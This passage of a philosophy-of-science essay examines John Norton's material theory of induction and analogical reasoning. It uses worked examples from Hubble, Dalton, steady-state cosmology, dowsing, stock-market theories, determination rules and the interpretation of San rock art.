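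The proof uses formulas for the perimeter and area, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and the test for a maximum. All of these have counterparts for boxes. The total length of the edges is 4(*x* + *y* + *z*), the volume is *xyz*, the length is again fixed, and calculus has a similar test for functions of two variables. The analogy passes, so the guess about cubes is worth pursuing, and it is also true. If *x* + *y* + *z* = *c*, the volume is *xy*(*c* − *x* − *y*), and the test gives 2*x* + *y* = *c* and *x* + 2*y* = *c*, so all three edges are *c*/3. When *c* is 12, for example, the cube has volume 64, while a box with edges of 3, 4 and 5 has volume 60.

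The tests can also help the student who wondered whether the medians and altitudes of a triangle have counterparts in a tetrahedron. One proof for medians shows that the average position of the three corners lies on every median. A tetrahedron's four corners also have an average position, so the analogy for medians passes. A common proof for altitudes takes the point where two of them cross and shows that the third goes through it. Two lines that are not parallel must cross in a plane but need not cross in space, so the analogy for altitudes fails. The student could therefore have found a difference between the two guesses, but the result depends on which proof she knows. Some proofs for medians also begin with the point where two of them cross, and if she used one of those, the guess about medians would fail too, even though it is true.

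In these examples the student knows a great deal about both figures. The second test is easier to pass when the target is obscure, because a factor counts against the analogy only if we know the target lacks it. Suppose there are five critical factors, and we know only that the target has the first. The analogy passes. If we then learn that the target lacks the fifth, it fails. If we learn instead that the target has all five, it passes just as before, although the case for it is now much better. For a given set of factors, new knowledge can therefore never turn a failure under the second test into a pass, unless it corrects a mistake. We still need to know something about the target, because otherwise the analogy fails the first test.

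Bartha defends the tests by asking us to imagine knowing only as much about the source as we now know about the target. We should not then have dismissed the result for the source, since we might later have come to accept it, so we should not dismiss it for the target now. But we chose the source because the result holds there. The physicists who compared hydrogen to a string in 1871 could have compared it to a bell, whose overtones are generally not whole-number multiples of the lowest note. They knew so little about molecules that this analogy would have passed the tests too, making it a serious possibility that the spectral lines do *not* stand in simple ratios.

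Bartha can accept this, since two incompatible claims may both deserve investigation. He also imagines an advocate presenting the analogy to a polite but sceptical critic, and a good critic would have noticed the missing harmonics between the 20th and the 27th. Passing the tests is therefore more informative after a careful search for differences than before one. Where nobody can examine the target, as with a black hole, the search is limited and an analogy can pass with little scrutiny.

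### Can norms and aims make up for missing facts?

Some philosophers who share Norton's doubts about universal rules think that induction depends on more than facts. Steel (2005), in *The Facts of the Matter*, argues that theories of induction disagree mainly about the proper standards and aims of induction, and that facts about the case do not settle these disputes. Reiss lists six things besides facts that drive inductive inferences: theories, idealisations, purposes, ethical norms, methodological norms and conceptual norms. If they are right, someone with few facts may have something else to guide their inferences.

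Reiss illustrates methodological norms with a scientist who has made 100 measurements with an average of 0.2 and asks a statistician whether the true average differs from zero. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the result is two standard deviations from zero. A classical statistician, who is concerned with how often a procedure leads to mistakes, will ask why the scientist stopped at 100. If the scientist had always planned to stop there, a result this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the true average is zero, so it is significant by the usual standard. But if the scientist would have taken another 100 measurements after a disappointing result and tested again, the whole procedure gives a false alarm about 8% of the time, and the same data no longer meet the standard. A Bayesian ignores the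 plan because it does not affect how probable the measurements are under each hypothesis.

Reiss says that the two statisticians agree on all the facts, so only a norm can decide between them. Norton replies that the facts they agree on don't include those needed to justify using either method. There may be no such facts, in which case one or both methods are unwarranted. This is consistent with his theory, but it leaves the scientist without an answer. The statisticians are also answering different questions. One statistician asks how often a procedure like this misleads people, and the stopping plan is part of that procedure. The other asks how well the measurements support a hypothesis. Which question to ask depends on what the scientist wants to know, but the answer to that question doesn't.

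Norton says much the same about purposes. Cosmologists often assume that matter is spread perfectly evenly through the universe, which is not quite true. The error is harmless when they infer the temperature of the early universe from the faint radiation that still fills space. It would ruin an inference about how galaxies formed, because galaxies grew from the slight unevenness that the assumption leaves out. Cosmologists choose which inference to make according to their interests, but facts about the universe determine whether the assumption is accurate enough for it.

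Ethical norms do not make up for missing facts either. Reiss suggests that when a new and very deadly disease appears, it may be reasonable to relax the usual standard of evidence for a time. Regulators who do this accept a drug on less evidence, but they know no more about it than before. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, another chapter of his book, Norton argues that preferences for simple theories are convenient substitutes for more complicated background facts. If so, people who do not know those facts cannot tell whether the simpler theory is more likely to be true.

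### Supplying a fact or assuming one

Before the first atomic test, nobody had any record of nuclear explosions. A Bayesian could have assigned a probability to the test destroying the planet, but without the relevant physics it would have been a guess. Baker's schema would have supported the conclusion that the planet would survive, because it had survived every earlier bomb, but those bombs were all chemical. A meta-inductivist had no earlier forecasts of nuclear explosions to score, and could have used the physicists' record on other questions only by assuming that they would be as reliable on this one.

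Bartha's tests would have done rather better with the comparison to a coal mine. That comparison fails the second test, but only because physicists already knew that the reaction feared from the bomb was not chemical.

None of these methods supplies a missing fact. Priors and default schemas give definite answers when facts are scarce because they assume something about the domain, such as how to divide the possibilities or which properties go together. Meta-induction and the articulation model assume much less, but meta-induction offers little until there is a track record, and the articulation model supports only the conclusion that something is worth investigating. With the same few facts, then, the rivals also cannot justify the verdicts and beliefs that localist theories are faulted for not providing. The objection is stronger as a complaint about the lack of guidance on what to investigate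 first. Bartha gives some advice on this and Norton gives very little, though Norton grants that an account like Bartha's "could be quite useful in practical investigations".

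## Can we reason from facts that are only assumed or are disputed?

People who lack a warranting fact can assume one, as long as they keep track of having done so. Norton thinks almost every new science starts this way, because at first investigators know too little to make any far-reaching induction with confidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Propose a fact that would warrant the inference if it were true. This is the provisional hypothesis.
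2. Make the inference as if the hypothesis were true.
3. Treat the conclusion as provisional, together with everything that depends on it.
4. Look for independent support for the hypothesis, and give up the inference if none turns up.

Norton calls the obligation in the last step an inductive debt. He compares provisional hypotheses to the stones of a half-built arch, which would fall without scaffolding. Once the last stone is in place, the stones hold one another up and the builders can remove the scaffolding.

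A scientist adopts a provisional hypothesis to support some other claim. The hypothesis itself has to be supported later, by separate inferences with warranting facts of their own. Stoney's idea that hydrogen molecules vibrate like strings was a hypothesis of this kind, and nobody ever supplied the later support. This use of a hypothesis differs from the textbook test, in which a scientist deduces an observation from the hypothesis and checks whether the observation occurs.

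### Hubble and the missing distances

In *A Relation Between Distance and Radial Velocity Among Extra-Galactic Nebulae*, Edwin Hubble (1929) announced that galaxies are moving away from us at speeds proportional to their distances. He knew the speeds of 46 galaxies from shifts in the colour of their light, but he had independent estimates of distance for only 24. Norton has reconstructed how Hubble used the other 22.

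Even the 24 distances involved assumptions, although Hubble described them as "believed to be fairly reliable". He calculated them by comparing how bright a star or galaxy looks with how bright it really is. A lamp that looks a hundredth as bright as an identical lamp nearby, for example, is ten times as far away. In the nearest galaxies, Hubble could pick out stars that brighten and dim at a rate that depends on their true brightness. For most of the others he used two provisional hypotheses: that the brightest stars in every galaxy are equally bright, and that galaxies cluster around a common average brightness, though the brightest galaxy might be a hundred times as bright as the faintest. That range makes the distance of any single galaxy uncertain by a factor of ten, but the errors largely cancel when averaged over many galaxies.

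Using the 24 distances, Hubble found that speed increases by about 500 kilometres per second for every megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years) of distance. He then assumed that the same law held for the other 22 galaxies and used it to calculate their distances from their speeds. From these distances and the galaxies' apparent brightnesses, he worked out how bright they really were.

This last calculation could have gone wrong. Suppose two galaxies look equally bright, but one is receding at 250 kilometres per second and the other at 1,000. The law puts them at half a megaparsec and two megaparsecs. The second is four times as far away, so it must really be sixteen times as bright. If speed had nothing to do with distance, calculations like this would have given widely scattered values for the true brightnesses. Instead, the values clustered much like those for the galaxies whose distances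 Hubble already had, which supported both the law and the hypothesis about brightness.

Hubble also compared the average speed of the 22 galaxies with their average distance, and Norton counts the agreement as further support. But the agreement was close to automatic, because on Norton's account Hubble calculated the average distance from a true brightness that he had obtained by assuming the law.

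The better check was also limited, because it could reveal a fault in the proportional law but not an error that affected all of Hubble's distances alike. By 1958 astronomers had reduced the figure of 500 to about 75, because his distances were much too short. If every distance is seven times too short, every true brightness comes out 49 times too low in both groups, and the groups still match.

### Dalton and the formula for water

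John Dalton, who set out his atomic theory of chemistry from 1808, knew that eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen to make water. But he needed water's formula to work out the relative weights of the atoms, and he could not find the formula without already knowing those weights. If a molecule of water has one atom of each element, an oxygen atom is eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. If the formula is H₂O, the oxygen atom is sixteen times as heavy, and if the formula is HO₂, it is only four times as heavy.

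Dalton broke this circle by assuming that atoms combine in the simplest available ratio, which gave him HO as the formula for water. According to Norton, the assumption never gained independent support, and chemists abandoned it but took about half a century to find something better. The solution that Stanislao Cannizzaro circulated at a congress in Karlsruhe in 1860 used two other hypotheses.

In 1811, Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. If so, the densities of gases show the relative weights of their molecules. Oxygen is about 16 times as dense as hydrogen, and water vapour about 9 times. If a hydrogen molecule weighs one unit, an oxygen molecule therefore weighs about 16 and a water molecule about 9, made up of one unit of hydrogen and eight of oxygen. The water molecule contains as much hydrogen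 as a hydrogen molecule but only half as much oxygen as an oxygen molecule, so oxygen molecules must be able to split in two. Similar reasoning about hydrogen chloride shows that hydrogen molecules can split as well. If each half is one atom, water is H₂O.

The second hypothesis was the law of Dulong and Petit, according to which an atom of any solid element takes about the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. A gram of copper takes about three times as much heat to warm as a gram of lead, so it must contain about three times as many atoms, each about a third as heavy. Chemists could thus estimate atomic weights without measuring gases and compare the results with the estimates from gases. Physicists later derived Avogadro's hypothesis from their theory that gases consist of moving molecules, which gave the hypothesis more of the support it had lacked when chemists first assumed it.

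### A universe without a beginning

Hubble's mistake about distances helped make another hypothesis attractive. An expansion rate of 75 kilometres per second per megaparsec suggests that the galaxies began to separate about 13 billion years ago, but Hubble's figure of 500 suggests only about two billion, which is less than the age of the oldest rocks on earth. In 1948 Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed what they called the perfect cosmological principle, that the universe looks the same on the large scale at all times as well as in all places. A universe that obeys this principle has no beginning, so the age of the rocks does not conflict with it.

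The resulting theory, steady-state cosmology, requires new matter to keep appearing. When the distances between galaxies double, the volume they occupy grows eightfold, so seven eighths of the matter in that volume must be new to keep the density the same.

In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint radio waves from space that turned out to fill the universe. Supporters of the big bang theory explained them as heat left over from a hot early universe. Norton argues that deciding between this theory and its rival, the steady-state theory, took roughly three decades, although textbooks often say that the 1965 discovery finished the steady-state theory. Penzias and Wilson had measured only one wavelength, 7.4 centimetres, and only measurements at many wavelengths can show that radiation comes from heat. A NASA satellite made conclusive measurements in 1989. Big bang theorists also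 had to explain how the early universe could have reached an even temperature.

Steady-state theorists looked for another source for the radiation. One suggestion was that space is slightly opaque, so it absorbs radiation and re-emits it as heat. But space that opaque would have hidden distant radio sources that astronomers could see. Another suggestion, that tiny iron whiskers turn starlight into heat radiation, also failed. The theorists never found independent support for their principle, and the world turned out to be, in Norton's word, "inhospitable" to inferences that relied on it.

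### How people pay an inductive debt

Hubble and Cannizzaro could both check their hypotheses without simply repeating the original inference. Norton's chapter *The Use of Hypotheses in Determining Distances in Our Planetary System* has another example. In the earth-centred system of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, observations did not fix the planets' relative distances, so Ptolemy calculated them by assuming that the regions in which the planets move are packed together without gaps. Copernicus assumed instead that the planets circle the sun. Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the sun. When it is that far away, our line of sight just touches its orbit and meets the line from Venus to the sun at a right angle, so the orbit's radius is sin 46°, or about 0.72, times the earth's distance from the sun. Astronomers later found a great deal of independent evidence for Copernicus's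 hypothesis, above all in Newton's mechanics, but never found any for Ptolemy's packing.

Dalton's assumption was hard to check, because a chemist who found a surprising combining weight could adjust the atomic weights to fit it. The principle behind steady-state cosmology failed, but it was easier to check, which is a merit. So before relying on a hypothesis, it is worth asking what else would be different if it were false, and whether anyone can check for that difference. This helps in choosing which candidate to investigate first, a choice on which Norton's advice to "seek truths" gave little guidance.

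Reasoning from assumed facts does not help anyone think of candidate hypotheses. In a review of Norton's 2024 book, Molly Kao suggests that scientists might use the familiar general rules of induction to arrive at hypotheses, even if those rules do not warrant anything. Norton replies that he has taken no position on this and that only historical studies could settle it.

The procedure also gives less help with what to believe before the assumed hypotheses have been supported. In 1830, nearly twenty years after Avogadro proposed his hypothesis, chemists still had no decisive reason to prefer it to its rivals. They could properly conclude that if Avogadro was right and hydrogen and oxygen molecules each have two atoms, then water is H₂O. But Norton has no rule for how confident they should have been that Avogadro was right.

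It can be hard to keep treating a conclusion as provisional. Physicists long treated the neutrino, a particle that hardly interacts with matter, as having no mass. Norton notes that this seemed reasonable because early measurements gave a value near zero. Physicists later found that neutrinos change from one type to another as they travel, which requires them to have some mass. The mistake was easy to correct because little else depended on it.

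### Can two hypotheses support each other?

In many of Norton's examples, each of two hypotheses follows from the evidence with the help of the other. Newton compared the moon with a falling stone. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre as the stone, and it accelerates towards the earth at about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The stone accelerates at about 9.8, which is about 3,600 times as much, and 3,600 is 60 squared. If the force on the moon weakens with the square of distance, then at the earth's surface it would produce the same acceleration as the stone's weight does, so the two are presumably the same force. Conversely, if they are the same force, it must weaken with the square of distance between the earth and the moon.

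Two reviewers of Norton's book questioned such circles. According to Norton, Julien Tricard objected that a claim can support others only if it already has support. This is a different complaint from the regress objection. Raphael Scholl wondered how two deductions could together make an induction. Norton answers that the circle also includes measurements, without which neither hypothesis would follow, and that the hypotheses in such pairs also have other support. For example, the square law also fits the motions of the planets.

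The support from elsewhere matters more than Norton's picture of an arch suggests. The two accelerations are equally compatible with both hypotheses being false, since the force on the moon might weaken with the cube of distance and have nothing to do with falling stones. Two provisional hypotheses cannot justify each other until at least one of them has support from outside the pair.

Tricard also doubted that a finite number of observations could support a law of unlimited scope unless they were combined with a metaphysical principle. Norton replies that a provisional hypothesis of unlimited scope can take the place of that principle at first, provided that scientists later find support for the hypothesis. The strength of this reply depends on how likely they are to find it.

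### Rival facts and rival logics

Hubble's calculation also depended on the assumption that the shift in a galaxy's light towards red shows that it is moving away. The astronomer Halton Arp disputed this because he had found galaxies that seemed to be joined together but had very different red shifts. Quasars look like stars and have very large red shifts, so on the standard view they were far away and therefore enormously bright. Arp thought they were nearby and much less remarkable.

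Each conclusion was drawn from the same light but relied on a different view of the facts. This is awkward for a localist theory of induction, because people who disagree about the facts of a domain will also disagree about what the evidence supports, and they have no neutral rule of induction to settle the disagreement. At worst, every theory would have its own inductive logic, which Norton calls "inductive anarchy". Conspiracy theorists already reason this way. If they assume that a hidden power is fabricating the evidence, they can treat strong evidence against the conspiracy as a sign of that power's skill.

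Norton answers that competition of this kind is unstable. Suppose new evidence slightly favours one of two theories. Its supporters then have better reason to rely on its facts, and can use them to warrant further inferences, some of which add to its support. Meanwhile, supporters of the other theory lose warranting facts. A small lead therefore grows, just as a pencil balanced on its tip falls faster once it begins to tilt. For example, astronomers came to see quasars as the bright centres of distant galaxies, probably powered by huge black holes. This explained their brightness, which supported the standard view of their distance and made Arp's alternative harder to defend.

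The argument holds only if the theories disagree about something that observation can decide, and if researchers keep collecting evidence and accept what they find. Norton also says the weaker side may recover.

One of Norton's own examples suggests that a lead can matter less than the image of the pencil implies. Astronomers had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and then found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also proved irregular, they had good reason to expect more unseen matter, and some looked for a planet called Vulcan. They found neither Vulcan nor enough other matter to explain the irregularities, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity gave exactly the right orbit. The success with Neptune had licensed further inferences, as Norton says a lead does, but those inferences were wrong, and the contest ended because astronomers could check them.

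Winning the competition also shows only that a theory is better supported than the rivals people have thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists often fail to conceive of serious alternatives to their theories. Norton replies that this does not affect his claim that a mature science will not have two equally well-supported theories, whether or not anyone has yet thought of the best one. His reply is fair, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs to know whether to trust the winning theory.

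### Four centuries of dowsing

Dowsers walk across land holding a forked twig, which they expect to move when they pass over metal ore or underground water. Norton follows the dispute from the sixteenth century, when miners in what is now Germany used the method. He judges that believers and sceptics were then about equally well placed. Believers could compare the effect of ore on a twig to that of a magnet on iron. Georgius Agricola, who gave the first long account of dowsing in 1556, objected that a magnet pulls iron towards itself and does not twist it in circles. But magnetism was so poorly understood that people still believed garlic juice would weaken a magnet, and it was reasonable to guess that some similar, undiscovered force moved the twig. A century later the chemist Robert Boyle admitted that he did not know what to conclude.

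By 1900 physicists had a precise theory of electricity and magnetism that ruled out such a force. The sceptics had also learned that dowsers can move the twig through small muscle movements they don't notice. Geologists had found that underground water is so widespread in many places that a well dug at random often reaches it.

What a successful well shows depends on how common underground water is. If water lies under only one spot in a hundred, a dowser has a one in ten billion chance of finding it five times out of five by luck. If it lies under 95 spots in a hundred, that chance is about 77%. Villagers who believed that water was scarce were right, given that belief, to be impressed.

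In the twentieth century, dowsers failed well-designed tests. Norton observes that the sceptics' gains reinforced one another. Because physics allowed no force of the kind dowsing would require, it was reasonable to attribute apparent successes to luck, and the failed tests made it less likely that physicists had overlooked such a force.

The history fits Norton's claim, but he calls the pace exceptionally slow. A landowner deciding in 1700 whether to pay a dowser would have gained nothing from learning that the competition was unstable.

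### Four ways to predict share prices

Norton's other long example is still going on. Investors use four systems to predict the stock market, each with its own founding hypothesis.

| System | Founding hypothesis | What investors can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental analysis | Every share has an intrinsic value, and its price eventually moves towards it | Shares priced below their value will rise in the long run |
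| Technical analysis | The psychology of traders leaves recurring patterns in prices and in the volume of trade | The start of a pattern indicates how it will continue |
| Random walk | Successive price changes are independent, with a finite average and spread | Only the odds of gains and losses of various sizes |
| Fractal analysis | Price changes follow the same rules over a day, a month or a year | The odds again, with large jumps much more likely |

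Suppose a share's price has risen to three peaks, with the middle one highest. Technical analysts call this pattern "head and shoulders" and expect the price to fall. Random walk theorists think the pattern indicates nothing. Fundamental analysts ignore it and study the company's accounts.

Two of the systems, the random walk and Benoit Mandelbrot's, have converged because both sides treated the question as one for statistics and could settle most of their differences by examining prices. On a random walk, the changes over a long period follow a bell-shaped curve, and a change of six standard deviations or more happens about once in 500 million. At one change per trading day, that is once in about two million years, but markets crash much more often. Mandelbrot, a mathematician, proposed curves on which the probability of a change larger than *u* falls off as 1/*u*ᵃ, with *a* less than 2.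 Doubling the size of a large change then makes it less than four times as rare.

The other disputes have not ended. Critics of technical analysis have pointed out since the 1920s that graphs of coin tosses show the same patterns as share prices. Norton rightly finds this inconclusive, since patterns in real prices might have a different cause. The important question is whether the patterns predict anything. He cites studies that found no predictive power, but also one from 2007 that claimed to find it in two of three patterns. The investor Warren Buffett argued against the random walk by describing nine funds that had beaten the market by wide margins over long periods, all by buying shares for less than he thought they were worth. A critic can reply that among thousands of funds a few will do very well by luck. Buffett answered that he had identified most of these investors before their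 success.

On Norton's account, better evidence on any of these questions would begin to settle the dispute in favor of one system. For example, if a single pattern proved reliable, price changes would not be independent where it occurred. The same mechanisms probably move prices across the whole market, so other patterns would become more credible too. He suspects that the dispute continues for social reasons. New traders keep arriving who know only one system, and the experts are too attached to their own methods.

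Other reasons concern the evidence. Suppose a fund's true average lead over the market is two percentage points a year, and its lead varies from year to year with a standard deviation of ten points. After *n* years, the observed average lead has a standard deviation of 10/√*n* points. This takes a hundred years to shrink to one point, at which an average lead of two points is two standard deviations above zero. Few funds last that long, and none keeps the same managers throughout.

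The facts may also change when people learn them. Norton reports an old argument against technical analysis, that traders who knew of a reliable pattern would all act on it immediately and destroy it. If that is right, evidence for a pattern need not give technical analysts a growing lead, because publishing the evidence may make the pattern disappear. Acceptance of the random walk could also undermine it. If most investors accepted it and stopped studying companies, mispriced shares would last longer and be easier to find. A theory's lead can therefore shrink because people have noticed it, while Norton's argument depends on leads growing.

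### When the evidence is out of reach or comes too late

Norton holds that if no possible observation could decide between two theories, their difference lies outside empirical science. But an observation can be possible in principle and still be unavailable. For example, someone could once have asked the Moche potters why they marked their pots. If no further trace of the answer survives, the evidence may never favour either of two hypotheses about the marks, even though they disagree about a matter of fact. Norton accepts that the evidence for a theory may be insufficient at a given time. He calls this a temporary shortcoming if the science matures, and admits that otherwise it is not temporary.

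Sometimes the observation that would settle a question is the event people fear. Before the first atomic test, physicists could not wait for the explosion to show whether it was safe, so they had to rely on indirect evidence.

People who cannot wait for a dispute to end can look for conclusions that follow from every competing hypothesis. Whether water was HO or H₂O, a chemist who wanted to turn 40 grams of oxygen into water needed 5 grams of hydrogen. Many nineteenth-century chemists worked with such combining weights without relying on claims about atoms. Conclusions shared by all the hypotheses could still be false if the truth is something nobody has thought of.

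Reasoning from disputed facts works only when the rival theories agree about the matter at hand. For example, an investor has to decide whether to sell a share whose price has just formed a head and shoulders pattern. Technical analysis favours selling, but the random walk theory gives no reason to sell, so the investor has no shared conclusion to act on.

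## How far do weaker, partial facts carry an inference?

On a localist theory, a weak fact can warrant a weak conclusion, so people who lack a stronger fact do not always have to suspend judgment or assume something without evidence. For example, an investor who does not know which theory of the market is right may still know that prices crash more often than a bell-shaped curve implies. The investor cannot predict next month's prices from this, but has a good reason not to borrow heavily to buy shares. It is hard, however, to tell how weak the conclusion has to be.

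### Dividing an army and dividing a dose

Genta, who asked how anyone could choose between rival facts of analogy, also offered a counterexample to Norton's theory, a comparison well known in psychology between a general besieging a city and a doctor treating a tumour. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. The many roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups, which converge on the fortress by different roads. The readers then had to help a doctor whose rays, if strong enough to destroy a stomach tumour, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. Those who got a hint to use the story tended to find the parallel solution of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from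 different directions.

Norton replies that the analogy is poor on any theory. The only obvious similarity between the two cases is that something divisible acts on a target, and this fact "warrants little". A hammer is also divisible, but ten tiny hammers don't drive a nail better than one whole hammer. He adds that the analogy would be stronger if collateral damage grew faster than the force applied, because dividing the force would then reduce the damage.

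If the damage along each path is proportional to the square of the ray's strength, one ray of strength 10 does 100 units of damage to healthy tissue, while ten rays of strength 1 do 10 units in total. If damage is proportional to strength, dividing the dose makes no difference. If damage is proportional to the square root of strength, one strong ray does about 3.2 units and ten weak ones do 10, so dividing the dose increases the damage.

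The doctor can conclude that dividing the dose spares healthy tissue without knowing exactly how damage depends on a ray's strength. Let *D*(*f*) be the damage from a ray of strength *f*. If *D*(*f*)/*f* rises as *f* rises, then *n* rays of strength *f*/*n* do less total damage than one ray of strength *f*, provided they travel by separate paths. The doctor would need to know more to work out how much tissue the patient keeps, or whether the weak rays will add up to a cure when they meet.

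Norton is right about which fact matters, but he underrates Gick and Holyoak's original example, which already includes that fact in both halves of the comparison. In the example, sending a large force down one road would also destroy the neighbouring villages, and weak rays do not harm healthy tissue.

A fact can also be weak because it is only roughly true. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls by friction and also loses heat to them. Engineers can easily find the friction from the drop in pressure, but the heat loss is much harder to measure. The Reynolds analogy connects the two by the equation St = *f*/8, where *f* is now the friction factor and St, the Stanton number, measures the rate of heat transfer. According to Norton, the equation fails for liquids and for smooth flow, and it is a fairly poor approximation even for gases in turbulent flow. If measurements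 on similar gases have never shown an error of more than a fifth, a friction factor of 0.02 supports the conclusion that the Stanton number is between 0.002 and 0.003.

### Knowing which factors matter

People often know what an outcome depends on without knowing how it depends on it. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), made this kind of knowledge precise because they wanted a computer to draw analogies only when they were justified. They describe two cars, John's and Bob's, both 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same type. If John's is worth $3,500, Bob's probably is too. If John's is red, that is no reason to think Bob's is red. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so similarity can't explain the difference.

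Davies and Russell's explanation is that we know a determination rule for value but none for colour. A car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value. In general, factors *F* determine an outcome *G* if, for any two things *x* and *y*, *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*) implies *G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*). The rule alone does not give any car's value, so we still have to look at the value of John's. Davies and Russell require that the rule not be enough by itself, because an analogy would be redundant if we could work out the value of Bob's car without it.

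They also point out that people usually have determination rules before they have a detailed theory. Nobody can deduce the grammar of a language from facts about the nation that speaks it, but nationality determines native language, with a few exceptions such as the Swiss. To find the native language of Jack, who is from the United Kingdom, their program therefore looks up Jill, who is from there too. It ignores Giuseppe from Italy, although he and Jack are both men and six feet tall.

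Model ships work on the same principle. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* describes how the physicist Edgar Buckingham generalised Froude's method in 1914. If we know which ratios determine the quantity we want, and those ratios are the same in the model and the full-sized system, we can predict one from the other, often without knowing the underlying laws.

*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that determination rules make analogy purely deductive. The objection holds when the rule is certain and the two cases match on every factor. But people accept most such rules on inductive grounds, and often some of the factors are unknown.

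Suppose a buyer knows that Bob's car matches John's in make, model, design and engine, but does not know its year or condition. The determination rule alone gives neither a price nor a price range, because it does not include how much year or condition affects price. The buyer needs a further fact about the size of these effects. The table shows what the buyer could infer from different facts of this kind, assuming that the effects of year and condition multiply.

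| What the buyer knows about year and condition | Value of Bob's car |
|---|---|
| Both are the same as for John's car | $3,500 |
| Year changes the value by at most 5% either way, and condition by at most 10% | about $2,990 to $4,040 |
| Year changes the value by at most 20% either way, and condition can lower it by up to 50% or raise it by up to 10% | $1,400 to $4,620 |
| Nothing about how much they matter | no range |

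Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. If Bob asks $1,200, the car is cheap on either range. If he asks $2,500, it is certain to be cheap only on the narrower one.

When a range is too wide to be useful, researchers can sometimes make more of the factors match. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* gives the example of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which the nerve cells that control muscles die. People get it when the gene SMN1 is faulty, and a backup gene, SMN2, partly makes up for the fault. Mice have only one such gene, with no backup. They stay healthy with one working copy of it and die before birth with none, so they never develop the disease naturally. Researchers therefore study it in genetically engineered mice.

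### San practices and ancient paintings

Archaeologists seldom know which factors determined what ancient people did, let alone how much each one mattered. Bartha used the interpretation of rock art through San religious practices as an example where the fact of analogy is too vague to support an inference. In *Ethnographic Analogy, the Comparative Method, and Archaeological Special Pleading* (2016), Currie finds two inferences in this example, which rely on different facts.

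One example concerns rock paintings made in southern Africa some 3,000 years ago. The modern San do not paint on rock, but their stories, dances and rituals contain motifs that also appear in the paintings. For example, the eland, a large antelope, represents the power of a shaman in trance. If the painters were the cultural ancestors of the San, and the meaning of the eland has lasted, San traditions can help explain the paintings. The strength of this inference depends on how much time has passed and how easily such meanings change.

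Nothing comparable connects the San with the painters of European caves. The inference from one to the other relies on a fact about perception. People in altered states of consciousness tend to see certain simple patterns, whatever their culture, and similar patterns appear on the cave walls. The passage of time matters less to this inference than the number of separate societies that show the same connection between trance and painting.

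Currie argues that biologists reason in both of these ways, and one of his examples shows how a weak fact can support a modest conclusion. *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. It may have descended from a larger species that shrank there, as the island's elephants did. A standard model of dwarfism counted against this. Brains finish growing before bodies do, so a dwarfed species should have a large brain for its size, but the brain of *Homo floresiensis* was only half as big as the model predicts. Other researchers then found that extinct pygmy hippos did not fit the model either. This shows that the model has exceptions, which weakens one argument against dwarfism in *Homo floresiensis*. A few hippos, which are not much like humans, cannot show that the species was a dwarf.

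Many archaeologists distrust all comparisons with living peoples. Currie quotes Holly Hayter, who holds that such comparisons provide hypotheses but never answers, since there are "no such things as cultural laws". He replies that the inference needs only a sufficiently stable custom, not a law, and that archaeologists can investigate how stable a custom is. In one study, Hopi people in the American Southwest identified objects from a grave about a thousand years old and correctly predicted what else was in it. They may simply have known such sites well, as Currie admits, but this is the right kind of check of stability. He doubts many inferences from descendants to ancestors because human culture changes so easily, though he thinks song, story and ritual may preserve some of it.

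The southern African inference also requires that ancestors of the San made the painting in question. Smith and Ouzman (2004), in *Taking Stock*, identified a separate tradition of roughly pecked and finger-painted geometric images, which they attribute to Khoekhoen herders. *History debunked*, an article on the Bradshaw Foundation's website, adds that more than one people made the region's rock art and that few images have direct dates. How well San beliefs guide interpretation may therefore vary from one rock face to the next.

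### Combining weak lines of evidence

Since no single fact of this kind settles what a painting meant, archaeologists combine several. Currie takes the idea of horizontal independence from the philosopher Alison Wylie. Lines of evidence are horizontally independent when they come from different sources and support the same hypothesis. Wylie's example is dating, where archaeologists compare radiocarbon, tree rings, magnetic orientation and changes of style. Agreement between these methods is impressive because an error in one would not normally produce a matching error in another.

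Suppose a radiocarbon date and a tree-ring date for a wooden house each have a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If they go wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and the chance that they agree on a wrong date is smaller still. But both methods date the wood, not the house. If the builders reused an old beam, both will give the same wrong answer. Suppose this has a 5% chance of happening and accounts for half of each method's errors. The chance that both dates are wrong is then just over 5%, and no number of further tests on the beam will bring it below 5%. Pottery from under the floor would help more, because reused timber does not affect its age.

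An inference in physics has a similar limit. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019) modelled how experiments on several kinds of laboratory system might together support the existence of Hawking radiation. They found that the support eventually levels off as the number of systems grows. Any doubt about whether the laboratory systems resemble black holes affects all the experiments at once.

Combining evidence therefore still requires background facts. Archaeologists can tell that errors in two dates would be independent because they know how each dating method goes wrong. Without such knowledge, five lines of evidence that agree may provide no more support than one.

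Currie's main example of good practice is harder to judge. The archaeologist Christine VanPool points out that nicotine in large doses reduces the colours people see to white, yellow and black, while peyote, a cactus drug, produces vivid ones. Currie concludes that a site with tobacco remains, pipes, and white, yellow and black images points clearly to shamans who used tobacco. But the pipes and the tobacco are hardly separate evidence, since people who smoked for pleasure would have left both. The colours do add separate evidence, unless the painters could get no other pigments. Brightly coloured images of the same age nearby would rule that out and make the case much stronger.

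### Selected, conflicting and missing facts

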